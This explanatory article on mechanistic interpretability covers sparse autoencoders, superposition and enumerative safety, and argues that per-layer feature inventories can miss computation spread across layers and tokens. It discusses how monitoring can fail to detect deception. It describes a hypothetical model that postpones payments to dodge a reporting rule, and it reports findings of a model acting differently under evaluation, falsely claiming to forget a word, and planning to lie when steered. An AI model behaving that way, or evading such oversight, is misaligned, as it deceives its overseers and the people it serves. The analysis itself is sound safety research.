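# Computation spread across layers and tokens, and what a layer-by-layer list of features can miss

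## What a per-layer feature inventory is and what it is meant to prove

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside a trained neural network. Some researchers hope that it will one day let them argue that a model is safe by listing every property the model represents internally and checking that none of them takes part in dangerous behaviour. This hope is called enumerative safety. The lists made so far come from decomposing a language model's internal state one layer at a time and one word or word-piece at a time. Such a list is called a per-layer feature inventory.

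### Layers, token positions and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector for each token position. The vector has a fixed length, which is 512 numbers in Pythia-70M, a small model popular in research, and many more in commercial systems. It starts as an embedding, a learned vector that stands for the token, and each layer adds to it in turn. Researchers call this vector, followed through all the layers, the residual stream.

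Each layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions. For each position, it computes a weight for that position and every earlier one, then takes a weighted sum of vectors derived from those positions. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix to produce a longer vector, applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the original length. The entries of the longer vector are the block's neurons.

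Neither block overwrites anything. Both add their output to the stream, so the stream is a running sum, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, write it out as one. Let a₁ and m₁ stand for the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks of layer 1, a₂ and m₂ for those of layer 2, and so on, with h₀ for the embedding. Apart from some normalisation steps, the stream after layer 3 is

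h₃ = h₀ + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + a₃ + m₃.

Whatever layer 1 added is still in the sum at layer 3, unless a later block has added something that cancels it.

A forward pass is one run of the network from input to prediction. At the end, the stream at the last position yields a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software samples one token, appends it to the text and starts another forward pass on the longer text, so a model writing 1,000 tokens makes about 1,000 passes. Implementations usually store some results for earlier positions to avoid recomputing them, but the only new input to the next pass is the token just sampled. When the sampled tokens spell out intermediate reasoning before an answer, that text is called a chain of thought.

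### Three features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, use "feature" for a property of the input that a network represents as a direction in activation space, the space of vectors such as those in the residual stream. Suppose that "is written in French" has the direction w₁ and "mentions a dog" has the direction w₂. If the two features take the values f₁ and f₂ on some text, the activation vector contains f₁w₁ + f₂w₂. Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions of a feature and lean towards defining it as a property to which a large enough network would give its own neuron, though they say they are not much attached to this definition. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which the direction, or other geometric structure, must predict the presence of a concept and also play a causal part in what the model does with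 it. Compiling a list under the stricter definition requires intervening on each candidate feature, which is much more work than noting when it is active.

A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions. Superposition is the storing of more features than that, by letting their directions overlap. The smallest interesting case has three features and two dimensions. When the three are equally important and equally sparse (that is, equally seldom active), the best arrangement, as Elhage and colleagues note, is an equilateral triangle, with the directions 120 degrees apart:

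w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

The inner product of any two of these directions is −0.5. If only the first feature is active, with the value 1, the activation vector is (1, 0), and reading along the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The two negative readings are interference, and a ReLU sets them to zero, which makes the result exact. If the first and second features are both active with the value 1, the vector is (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. After the ReLU, both active features read as half their true value. If all three are active with the value 1, the vector is zero and so are all three readings.

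The arrangement is therefore worthwhile only if the features are seldom active together. If each of three features is active on one input in a hundred, independently of the others, two or more are active together on about 3 inputs in 10,000. If each is active half the time, this happens on half of all inputs. A toy network trained to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions kept only the two most important when the features were often active. When the five features were equally important and each was active 5 per cent of the time, a network stored all five, arranged as a regular pentagon.

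How well such features can be recovered depends on the decoder. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) consider two sparse features that share a single dimension. A decoder with a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly as they become sparser, while every linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

The features in the toy networks are known because the experimenters made the data, but nobody has that knowledge for a large language model. The main evidence for superposition in large language models is that single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Barez and colleagues point out that this can happen without superposition, which they still class as a hypothesis for such models. They also collect cases where a single direction does not describe well how a model represents something. Anyone who builds an inventory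 of directions assumes that these cases do not matter too much.

### Training a sparse autoencoder

If features overlap, listing the neurons does not list the features, so some method has to find the directions that represent them. The usual method is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained on the large network's activations. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) and *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) both applied SAEs to language models and were published within weeks of each other.

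The procedure begins with running the language model over a large body of text and recording the activation vector x at one chosen place in the network, for every token. An encoder turns x into a longer list of coefficients,

c = ReLU(Mx + b),

where M and b are learned. A decoder then rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of learned directions,

x̂ = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + c₃d₃ + …

Training adjusts all of this to make the quantity

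‖x − x̂‖² + α(c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + …)

as small as possible. The first term is the squared difference between the original and the rebuilt vector. The second is the sparsity penalty, and it pushes most coefficients to zero, so that only a few directions are in use for any one token. The number α sets the exchange rate between the two: a larger α gives fewer active entries and a worse reconstruction. Cunningham and colleagues also hold every direction to the same length. Otherwise the autoencoder could shrink its coefficients, lengthen its directions to match, and so escape the penalty without becoming any sparser. It would be more natural to penalise the number of nonzero coefficients directly, but that count has a derivative of zero almost everywhere and gives gradient descent nothing to follow.

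The set of learned directions is called the dictionary, and each entry is called a latent rather than a feature because it may not correspond to a feature that the model uses. The training objective rewards only faithful and sparse reconstruction, and there is no independent list of true features to check the result against. Shi and colleagues describe several ways latents can fail to match features. For example, a dictionary can split one feature of the network into several latents. More worryingly, they report an experiment in which autoencoders whose directions had hardly moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. A good score on those evaluations is therefore weak evidence that a latent corresponds to a feature.

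The reconstruction is never perfect. No entry in the dictionary describes the reconstruction error, x − x̂, so if the model uses something in it, the list will omit it. A small error does not prove that the dictionary shows how the model computes, since Barez and colleagues warn that a dictionary may reproduce the activations by a different route from the one the model takes.

Bricken and colleagues studied a very small language model, a transformer with a single layer and 512 MLP neurons. They trained dictionaries of various sizes, from 512 entries to 131,072, on 8 billion recorded activation vectors, and did most of their detailed analysis on one with 4,096. Because they chose the dictionary size, the length of an inventory does not measure how many features a model has.

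The latents in a dictionary have no labels, so Cunningham and colleagues had GPT-4 describe each one from passages on which it was active. A language model then used only the description to predict the latent's activity on other passages. The latent's interpretability score is the correlation between its predicted and actual activity. For the first five latents of layer 1 in one dictionary, the scores ranged from −0.11 ("actions performed by a subject or object") to 0.57 (the number 5, with weaker responses to personal names and some nouns). On average, the latents scored far higher than single neurons or the directions found by older statistical methods, but this advantage shrank in later layers and had almost disappeared by the last layer. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the dictionaries may work less well in later layers, or that the automatic labelling may work less well there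 because late features often matter for their effect on the output, and the labelling model was given only the input text.

### One dictionary per layer

To cover a whole model, researchers train at least one dictionary per layer, and the collected entries form the inventory. Each dictionary processes one vector at a time, taken from one layer at one token position in one forward pass. That vector may well carry information about earlier words, because attention can move information between positions. But the training objective doesn't connect an entry at layer 5 with an entry at layer 6, or what happens at one position with what happens at the next. Some later designs depart from this scheme. Crosscoders reconstruct several layers with one dictionary, and transcoders predict a block's output from its input.

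The list of features for a given model also depends on where in the layer the vectors come from. Bricken and colleagues used the neuron activations inside the MLP block. Cunningham and colleagues worked mainly on the residual stream, although their method applies equally to the MLP and attention blocks. Other researchers train dictionaries on a block's output. Suppose that the MLP block of layer 3 detects that a text is in French and adds the corresponding direction to the stream, and that no later layer cancels it. The direction is then part of m₃, and therefore of h₃ and every later sum. Dictionaries trained on the residual stream can therefore contain an entry for French at layer 3 and at every later layer, although the model computed the feature once. Dictionaries trained on block outputs would have the entry only at layer 3, if later blocks do no further work on it. Persistent features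 are features that a model computes once and then carries along in this way.

A residual-stream dictionary describes the state the network has reached, and a block-output dictionary describes the change one block has made. The residual-stream dictionary alone doesn't show which layer did the computing. The block-output dictionary gives more information about that, but it leaves out everything the block received and did not change.

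### What the list is for

The safety argument comes from the section "The Strategic Picture of Superposition" in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Elhage and colleagues want to be confident that a model will never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive people, but they acknowledge that it is unclear how anyone could show this. They propose obtaining "a universal quantifier over the fundamental units of neural network computation". A universal quantifier is the "for all" of formal logic. Someone who could show, from a complete list of a network's features, that none of them has a part in a given mechanism would have an argument that the mechanism does not exist.

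Behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but not that it is absent, as Barez and colleagues observe. A complete list of the features a network represents would also cover dangers that nobody had thought to test for, whereas a test set covers only what its makers put in. For the same reason, Elhage and colleagues reject the easier option of studying only a narrow range of inputs. Features that occur together within such a range tend to have perpendicular directions and are easier to disentangle, but the resulting account is of little use for safety, which requires one that holds for all inputs, including those unlike the training data.

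Superposition makes it hard to list a layer's features. Without superposition, a researcher could enumerate the features by enumerating the neurons, if each feature lined up with a neuron. If the features lay along other directions, the researcher could find one feature, remove its direction from the activations and look for the next. This procedure fails under superposition because the directions overlap, so removing one feature removes parts of others. Elhage and colleagues define a "solution to superposition" as any method that makes it possible to enumerate the features. They proposed training models without superposition, finding the overlapping directions after training, or combining the two.

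Bricken and colleagues tried the first route and abandoned it. They trained models so sparse that only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and found that single neurons still responded to unrelated things. This can happen because a neuron that responds to two features can give a lower loss than a neuron that responds to one. Suppose a model has one neuron that is either on or off, and exactly one of four features, A to D, is present at a time, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires for A alone, the model predicts A's token correctly and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training reduces loss, so it favors the neuron that fires for both. Bricken and colleagues therefore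 took the second route, using an SAE.

A complete list of features would make it easy to establish that a model has no "deceptive behavior" feature. In a side note that later discussion tends to overlook, *Toy Models of Superposition* says this "isn't quite what we want". A model that represents the world will represent the unpleasant things in it. A system that summarises crime novels or flags fraudulent e-mail needs some representation of deception, so finding one in its inventory is no cause for alarm. Elhage and colleagues would rather make a claim of the form "all 'deceptive behavior' features do not participate in circuits X, Y and Z", where a circuit is a set of features or components together with the connections by which they produce some behaviour.

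The claim "no such feature exists" can be checked against a list of features. Checking "no such feature takes part in circuit X" also requires knowing how features at one place in the network act on features at another. A per-layer inventory provides the list but not these connections, which have to come from somewhere else. Elhage and colleagues say only that it "may be possible" to build claims of the second kind.

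Olah (2023), who co-wrote *Toy Models of Superposition*, returns to the idea eight months later in an informal note, *Interpretability Dreams*. He would like to be able to make statements such as "a model will never lie". These statements concern the worst case outside the distribution of inputs, whereas machine learning normally deals in averages over that distribution. The only way he sees to make the problem easier is that one might restrict the statements to "deliberate" failures, but he says it is very unclear how to capture that notion. If researchers could solve both superposition and the problem of scaling their methods to large models, he writes, a complete set of features "might give one a hook to enumerate over". He calls this a "vague, highly speculative idea" and sees a significant chance that the wider research direction won't work.

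The label "enumerative safety" came into use around the same time. Cunningham and colleagues use it in their conclusion for the ambition of ruling out dangerous behaviour with a complete list of a model's features, and they credit the idea to Elhage and colleagues. The name doesn't convey Olah's reservations or the side note about circuits, so a reader who meets only the name could easily suppose that the plan is to search a list for the word "deception".

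### Complete enumeration as a goal in 2026

By 2026, complete enumeration was the aim of only one of several schools of interpretability. In their survey, Barez and colleagues distinguish "ambitious" interpretability, which seeks a full account of how a model computes, from "pragmatic" interpretability, which works on tasks where partial understanding is enough to be useful. In their example of pragmatic work, Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved differently when there were signs that it was being evaluated. Researchers found a direction in activation space that suppressed this awareness and could then observe how the model behaved, without explaining how the awareness arose. Proponents of the ambitious approach reply that partial understanding cannot rule out a hidden failure. Barez and colleagues rate that approach high on robustness to a deceptive model and low on scalability,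 and they cite one proponent's admission that present tools fall far short of the coverage the goal requires.

Incomplete coverage limits what an inventory can prove. Barez and colleagues imagine an analysis that covers 30 per cent of a model's computations and concludes that there is no deception circuit, when the circuit is in the other 70 per cent. They also imagine a team that inspects the 1,000 latents with the most sinister descriptions and misses one that contributes to deception but has an innocent description. Their remedy is to report the scope of every negative finding, for instance that no deception circuit turned up among the components with the top 10 per cent of attribution scores (a measure of influence on the output). This is sound practice, but the finding then no longer applies to all of the model's features. A single exception makes a claim about all features false, so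 a list that covers only most of a model cannot guarantee that the claim is true.

Even small models are hard to explain completely. Several teams have tried to reverse-engineer networks trained only on the operations of mathematical groups. The first explanation appeared in 2023, a second team argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and proposed another, and a third team showed in 2025 that both were incomplete. All three analyses were careful, and the networks were far simpler than any language model.

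Barez and colleagues also argue that examining every entry of every dictionary would not prove that the original model lacks a mechanism, because a dictionary is a separate model that imitates the original, and two networks can give the same output by different internal means. A failed search of the imitation supports only the conclusion that "we did not find the deception mechanism in the proxy model", which they judge to be far from a useful guarantee. They recommend interpretability as one safeguard among several and warn against requiring complete understanding before deployment in general, though they allow exceptions for high-stakes uses. They still list verifying the absence of a capability among the tasks that most need mechanistic methods, because behavioural testing cannot do it.

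## The argument that a full list at every layer can still be incomplete

Today's dictionaries leave gaps, and better training may close many of them. But one objection to enumerative safety would still stand even if every layer had a dictionary with no reconstruction error, every latent matched a feature the model uses, and every label were right. The objection concerns the kind of thing an inventory lists, rather than how carefully researchers compile it.

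### The argument by premise

The objection runs as follows.

1. The safety claim is a statement about every entry on a list: none of them takes part in dangerous behaviour.
2. Each entry is a direction at one layer and one token position.
3. Some computation that matters for safety is not a direction at one layer and one token position.
4. The list can therefore be full while the claim that the model is safe is false.

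The second premise follows from the usual definition of a feature. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, defines a linear feature at layer ℓ and position t as the value read along a fixed direction in the residual stream at that layer and position.

Whether the conclusion follows depends on how one reads the third premise. Showing that computation is spread across layers and tokens isn't enough to refute the safety claim. A plan may stretch over twenty layers or two thousand tokens and still include an entry such as "the user must not find out about this", which someone reading the list would catch. The safety claim fails only if some dangerous computation consists entirely of entries that look harmless individually, or relies on something that has no entry.

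### Four kinds of miss

Several layers may compute one feature together, so that each layer's list contains only a fragment and no fragment has the meaning of the whole. This is called cross-layer superposition. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) uses the term to mean that a few features, active at the same time in several layers, together encode one meaningful concept. The researchers first considered joining the vectors from all layers into one long vector and finding a single sparse code for it. They decided against this because a single code makes it hard to see how information moves from layer to layer, which separate lists show.

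A feature may also appear on the lists many times. A persistent feature such as "is written in French", computed once at layer 3 of a 40-layer model, has 38 entries in a full set of residual-stream dictionaries. Shi and colleagues cite a seven-step chain of such copies that cross-layer entries could replace at the first layer. Duplicates do not make the safety claim false, since repeating a harmless entry does not make it harmful, but they can still mislead. A reader may mistake the copies for successive stages of a computation, and an engineer who suppresses only the copy after layer 20 leaves layers 4 to 20 able to use the feature.

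A list can also contain every step of a procedure and still omit the procedure itself. A procedure is a circuit, or a long series of circuits, so no dictionary of features, however good, will contain an entry for it.

Finally, the meaning of an entry may depend on earlier steps. Suppose a model writes "call the two accounts A and B" and, 500 tokens later, decides to take money from B. The list at the later position correctly includes an entry for "the second of two options", but which account that refers to depends on what the model read and wrote 500 tokens earlier. An inspector could trace this back through the attention blocks, but only by following connections between positions, which the list doesn't record.

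### A feature split between two layers

The following example shows how a split feature is missing from some lists and not others. Let a be 1 if a message comes from a safety tester and 0 otherwise, and let b be 1 if it asks for code and 0 otherwise. The MLP block of layer 1 writes a + b along some direction d in the residual stream, and the MLP block of layer 2 writes a − b along the same direction.

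| (a, b) | Layer 1 writes | Layer 2 writes | Sum in the stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The sum is always 2a, so any later layer that reads along d gets a value that depends only on whether the message comes from a tester. Neither layer's output is enough to determine this on its own. Layer 1's output is 1 both for a tester who doesn't want code and for an ordinary user who does, and layer 2's output is 0 both for a tester who wants code and for an ordinary user who doesn't.

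If we train a dictionary on each block's output, the one for layer 1 will have an entry that is active whenever a or b is present. The one for layer 2 needs an entry for d, active on (1, 0), and another for −d, active on (0, 1), because the coefficients of a sparse autoencoder cannot be negative. An inspector who saw that the entry for d responds to testers who don't want code might well become suspicious. But that entry is inactive on (1, 1), where the message also comes from a tester. No entry in either dictionary is active exactly when a is present.

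A dictionary trained on the residual stream after layer 2 can have such an entry, because the stream along d holds 2a and nothing else. This still works if the two layers write along different directions. Say that layer 2 writes a − b along e, perpendicular to d. The stream then contains

(a + b)d + (a − b)e = a(d + e) + b(d − e).

The right-hand side is sparser because a message with only one of the two properties needs one active entry instead of two. Training that rewards sparsity should therefore favour an entry d + e for testers and an entry d − e for requests for code.

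Cross-layer superposition is one reason Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained their dictionaries on the residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model made by Anthropic. They expected this choice to reduce the problem, but it helps only with layers below the point where the vectors are taken. They used the middle layer, where the stream includes what earlier layers have added towards a feature but not what later layers will add. If a layer in the lower half of the model and a layer in the upper half each compute part of a feature, a dictionary trained at the middle layer captures only the first part, as a dictionary placed after layer 1 does in the example.

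Dictionaries trained on the residual stream after every layer would cover more, because the complete sum of the layers' contributions is present somewhere. But a layer may act on a partial sum before the rest arrives, or a later block may cancel one contribution before the last one is added. There is also no theory of how many features could be missed this way. Shi and colleagues found no published bound on the number of features that can be stored across layers. The known bounds concern recovery from one site of a given width, and we can't substitute the combined width of several layers without first specifying the joint representation.

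The example is invented, and only measurements with tools such as crosscoders can show how often trained models do anything like it. It does show that whether a dictionary misses this kind of computation depends on its location in the model. The example is a stronger argument against some inventories than against a residual-stream inventory with an entry for everything at every layer.

### A procedure made of ordinary steps

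The gap in the next example is harder to fix by moving the dictionary. A model handles a company's payments, and the company's bank must file a report on any recipient who gets more than 10,000 in a month. The payments to one recipient in one month are 4,200, then 3,900, then 2,700. As the model works through a long ledger, it adds each payment to a running total and compares the new total with 10,000. The total is 4,200, then 8,100, and would be 10,800 after the third payment.

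One program sends the bank a notice when the total passes the threshold. If a payment would take the total past the threshold, another program postpones it until the next month, so that no report is ever due. Both programs add, carry digits and compare, and both use features for numbers, payments and dates. "Send a message" and "postpone a payment" are ordinary actions, and a model that does office work should have features for them whatever it uses them for.

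The list of features in this case is like a processor's manual, which lists the instructions "add", "compare" and "jump". Even with a complete and correct manual, nobody could tell whether the machine is running a payroll or a virus, because that depends on the order of the instructions and on what each result leads to. In the model, this order extends over many tokens. It also extends over many forward passes if the model writes down its totals, which it must do once the sum needs more sequential steps than one pass allows.

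A defender of the inventory could fairly object that a model that delays payments to escape the reporting rule presumably represents both the rule and the goal of escaping it. A full list would then include both, and the inspector would find them. The example therefore works only for a model that has learned "postpone when the total would pass 10,000" as a habit, without representing the habit's purpose. Training could produce such a model, for instance by rewarding it whenever a month ends without a report. Whether much of capable models' dangerous behavior arises this way is an open question, and much of the argument depends on the answer.

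One could also add the connections to the list, recording that a "greater than" result leads to "postpone" in one model and to "notify" in the other. That would be the kind of circuit claim Elhage and colleagues preferred in their 2022 note.

### Why nothing can bypass a layer

Someone who knows how transformers work might reject this whole line of argument. Let H be the residual-stream vectors of all token positions at layer ℓ. The next attention block computes its attention weights, the vectors it sums and the result from H and the model's fixed weights. The MLP block then works on the updated vectors, which produces the vectors for the next layer. The same reasoning applies at each later layer up to the output, so the next-token probabilities are a function of H alone, however the lower layers produced it.

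Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, call this the residual Markov property. They prove it for every layer, from the embeddings upwards, in transformers that normalise the input to each block, which is the common design. They want to save memory, and the proof implies that the keys and values, the vectors that implementations store for earlier tokens, can be fully recomputed from the residual stream. They also tested the property on six models with between 135 million and 4 billion parameters. When they transplanted residual vectors between runs on different tasks, at each layer in turn, the patched and original output distributions were identical. Since the property follows from the architecture, the experiments mostly check that real implementations match the proof.

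This seems to imply that a full list for one layer is enough, with no need for entries that span several layers. No computation in the pass can bypass a layer, so the vectors at layer 5 already determine whether the model will do something dangerous in this pass, apart from the random choice of a token. The vectors at layer 6 do too. If there is no reconstruction error, the entries active at layer 5, together with their strengths and positions, also determine it.

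But the same reasoning applies to layer 0, where it gives an absurd result. Before the first block, the stream in these models holds only the token embeddings, so the vocabulary is a complete list for that layer, with one direction per token and no reconstruction error. A prompt's embeddings determine the output as fully as the vectors at any later layer do. Yet nobody would declare a model safe because its vocabulary contained no dangerous token. Entries can together determine the output even when none of them represents its cause, and an inspector who reads the list one entry at a time will find the cause only if a single entry represents it.

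The property also concerns all positions together, so a list that takes one position at a time can miss it. Suppose one position carries a bit p and another a bit q, each as likely to be 0 as 1, and the model misbehaves when they differ. An inspector who knows only one of the bits has learned nothing about whether the model will misbehave, and a position-by-position list has no entry for the pair. An attention head may later bring p to the position of q, and an MLP block may compute "p and q differ" there, which would be a feature at a single position with its own entry.

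The objection has some force here. Within a forward pass, anything that affects the next token must reach the last position by the final layer, so the joint content cannot stay scattered. But it may arrive only as a higher probability for one word than for another, and a list entry for an ordinary word does not reveal the joint content behind it.

Reconstruction error in today's lists weakens the objection further. Qasim and colleagues' proof is about whole vectors, but a dictionary reconstructs only part of each. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries with about 1, 4 and 34 million entries, and each accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. The part that determines a dangerous outcome could be in the remaining 35 per cent or less. Adding entries does not necessarily improve coverage. About 65 per cent of the entries in the largest dictionary were dead,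 meaning that they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which leaves roughly 12 million in use.

The proof also covers only one pass at a time. After the model samples a token, the next pass starts at the bottom, and its lower layers attend to the lower-layer vectors of earlier positions. A record of layer 20 alone does not in general contain those vectors. The text so far does determine them, but this is again the description in terms of vocabulary. Qasim and colleagues have ruled out a hidden channel around a layer, so anyone who argues for spread-out computation by appealing to such a channel is wrong, but the processor-manual problem remains.

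### "No such feature exists" and "none is active now"

An inventory of features could support the reassuring claim that the model has no feature for deception, or the weaker claim that no such feature is active on the given input.

The first is false for a capable model, as Elhage and colleagues expected. Templeton and colleagues found features in Claude 3 Sonnet for deception, power-seeking, treacherous turns and biological weapons. They distinguish between knowing about lies, being capable of lying, and actually lying. They think the more interesting question is when these features become active. For example, they want to know which features must be active or inactive for the model to give advice on weapons of mass destruction, and which become active when a user tries to talk the model out of its safety training.

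The researchers describe one case in which checking the active features was useful. A user asked the model to forget a word, which it cannot do, and the model claimed it had. A feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was among those active just before the answer. When they forced this feature to twice its maximum value, the model produced the word and explained that it could not really forget. Forcing up a different feature, for openness and honesty, also led to a truthful answer. Searching the feature labels for "deception" would not have found either one.

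False alarms are also a problem. When asked questions about itself, such as "How do you feel?", the model activated features for AI escaping human control, ghosts and souls, and people who say they are fine without meaning it. Templeton and colleagues warn against reading malice or feelings into this. A model might use a feature for dangerous AI while explaining that it is harmless.

Another of their experiments forced a feature for secrecy to five times its maximum, and the model planned in its private notes to lie to the user. High activity of that feature is thus enough to produce a lie, at least on that prompt. But a monitor that watches for the feature works only if the model cannot lie while the feature is inactive, and forcing the feature up does not test this.

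The payments example satisfies the second statement and is still dangerous. The model may well have a deception feature, but it stays inactive while the model postpones the payment. The second statement also concerns only one input, whereas the original hope was for a guarantee covering inputs that nobody has tried. That guarantee would require showing that the feature stays inactive on every input, or that the behaviour cannot occur without it.

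### The strong feature hypothesis

So far we have assumed that what a model represents within a layer is a set of directions, and have asked only whether some things need several layers or positions. Lewis Smith doubts this assumption in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). He wrote the essay while working on sparse autoencoders in Google DeepMind's interpretability team, and he stresses that the views are his own.

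Smith separates two versions of the idea that networks represent features as directions. In the weak version, some or many of the features a network uses are directions, and he thinks the evidence for this is good. In the strong version, all or the vast majority of them are. Finding many examples supports the weak version but does little to support the strong one. Much work with dictionaries also relies on the assumption that each direction has a single meaning that a person can understand in isolation. A large enough catalogue of features is a complete description of the model, as enumerative safety requires, only if both the strong version and this further assumption are true. Smith doubts that many researchers would defend the combination if it were stated explicitly, but he thinks their research plans often depend on it.

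Some of his doubts concern the catalogue itself. A model might represent coloured shapes with six features, three for colour and three for shape. A dictionary with more than six entries available may instead learn nine, one for each combination, such as "red circle". This longer catalogue is a worse account of the model. In the extreme, a dictionary could have one entry for every example in its training data.

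A program may also use variables that correspond to nothing in its input or output. Smith's example is a counter that records how many times a loop has run. The counter could have its own direction and an exact function, but someone who looked only at the passages where it is active would probably not work out what it does. He found a milder form of this problem in the small Pythia models. Certain latents tracked whether a noun was singular or plural in one kind of sentence, but seemed to represent something more specific when judged by the passages that activated them most strongly. He concludes that a feature's meaning lies in how the network uses it, which may vary from one context to another.

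His deepest objection comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who attacked the slogan "no computation without representation". A system represents a rule explicitly if some part of it encodes the rule, as a spreadsheet cell encodes a formula, and tacitly if it only behaves in accordance with the rule. A chess player who pictures the board still has to choose a move on the pictured board, which is the original problem again. At some point the player must act without consulting another representation, or the regress would never end. A network may likewise move knights correctly using many circuits and rules of thumb, none of which is a "knights move like this" feature.

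Smith applies this to AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, which combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Suppose it prefers move A to move B because a search 200 moves deep gave A the better expected result. The choice of A must be recorded somewhere, but the reason for it may be present only in the operation of the whole system. Smith would be fairly surprised to find a literal search of this kind inside a language model, and offers the example only as proof that tacit computation can exist. But many arguments about dangerous AI concern this kind of planning, and a system might pursue a goal as an animal pursues reproductive success, through many separate behaviours and without representing the goal anywhere. The habit in the payments example is a specific case of this.

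Some of the reader comments on the essay favour directions. One reader argued that we should expect directions where a network has to combine several things and make a decision about them in the same layer, because combining gives each its own subspace and a decision boundary has a direction perpendicular to it. Smith replied that such arguments are worth having, but that the question is empirical and the best reason to believe in directions is the number of robust examples.

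Another commenter thought that existing methods could not distinguish a false strong hypothesis from a true one whose features people cannot interpret. A third asked whether any experiment could, even in principle. Smith proposed looking for a structure that plainly serves some algorithmic function but does not fit the picture of independent directions, and pointed to published evidence of features that occupy more than one dimension. The third commenter suggested that ordinary MLP blocks are already such a structure because they are nonlinear. Smith agreed that this was the most straightforward reading, but said that *Toy Models of Superposition* had encouraged people to think otherwise.

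The MLP example is weaker than it looks because Elhage and colleagues claim only that the step from features to activation vectors is linear, not that computation is. They say the features themselves are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input. They also trained small networks to compute the absolute values of 100 sparse features with 40 neurons, where a network without superposition would need two neurons per feature. So a nonlinear block can take directions as input and still compute something useful from them. But they concede that one can build nonlinear representations that a network needs several layers to read, though they expect these to be inefficient. They add that even these count as linear if one admits more exotic features. Allowing such features makes the hypothesis hard to refute, a complaint Smith also makes.

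*On Implications of Scaling Laws on Feature Superposition* (Katta, 2024) gives a reason to doubt the strong version that does not depend on any philosophy of representation. Katta uses scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a model's loss from its number of parameters and the amount of its training data, to argue that two popular beliefs cannot both be true. The first is that sparse features represented linearly across a layer are a complete theory of how models represent things. The second is that two models with the same training data and equal performance learn identical features. The argument does not settle which belief to give up. Anyone who hopes to reuse one model's list of features for another needs the second belief, and would then have to accept that a list of directions within layers is incomplete.

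Smith is more confident in a later review of his essay, where he says that "is wrong" would have made a better title than "could be wrong". He thinks the regress rules out any version of the hypothesis in which a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, since one can then ask how the feature understands the concept. He finds it more defensible to claim that directions are a model's main internal format and leave open what they mean, though he is sceptical of that too. He says the field has largely moved away from the strong hypothesis and now values dictionaries as tools for exploration. Gaps matter less for that purpose, since a researcher looking for one example of worrying behaviour needs only the relevant feature to be on the list.

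## Features built jointly by several layers: cross-layer superposition and crosscoders

A feature that appears at many layers was not necessarily built by many layers. The earlier example of a feature split between two layers was hypothetical. Anyone looking for a real one has to rule out two ordinary explanations first.

### Carried, amplified or built jointly

In that example, a marks a message from a safety tester and b marks a request for code. If a researcher finds traces of a along some direction in the residual stream after layer 1 and again after layer 2, layer 1 may have computed the feature and layer 2 may have left it alone, which makes it a persistent feature. Layer 2 may instead have strengthened the feature that layer 1 computed. The third possibility, and the only one that is cross-layer superposition, is that each layer supplied a part that is ambiguous without the other,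 as when layer 1 writes a + b and layer 2 writes a − b.

| History of the feature | Layer 1 adds | Stream after layer 1 | Layer 2 adds | Stream after layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent | a | a | 0 | a |
| Formed, then amplified | a | a | a | 2a |
| Built jointly | a + b | a + b | a − b | 2a |

If the dictionary at layer 1 is perfect, it already has an entry for any persistent or amplified feature, and the later lists only repeat it. A jointly built feature gets its own entry only on the residual-stream lists, and only after layer 2. The objection to per-layer inventories therefore depends on cases of joint building. How strongly a feature shows at each layer is the easiest thing to measure, but it does not distinguish joint building from amplification. In both rows of the table, the part of the stream that varies with a has size 1 after layer 1 and size 2 after layer 2. The rows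 differ in whether the stream after layer 1 is enough to tell a from b.

Trained models may also contain mixtures. Layer 1 might compute a rough estimate of a, which layer 2 then refines. The list for layer 1 would then have an entry for this estimate, but an inspector would probably label it too vaguely.

### Why neighbouring layers can work side by side

It may seem odd that a model would divide one feature between layers that run one after the other. Write h for the residual stream and f₁ and f₂ for what two successive layers add to it. The model computes

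h + f₁(h) + f₂(h + f₁(h)).

If the second layer makes no use of what the first has written, then f₂(h + f₁(h)) equals f₂(h), and the result is

h + f₁(h) + f₂(h).

Both layers now work on the same input, and their order doesn't matter. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, a research note from Anthropic, describe neighbouring layers as "almost parallel branches" with one extra connection that lets the earlier layer influence the later one.

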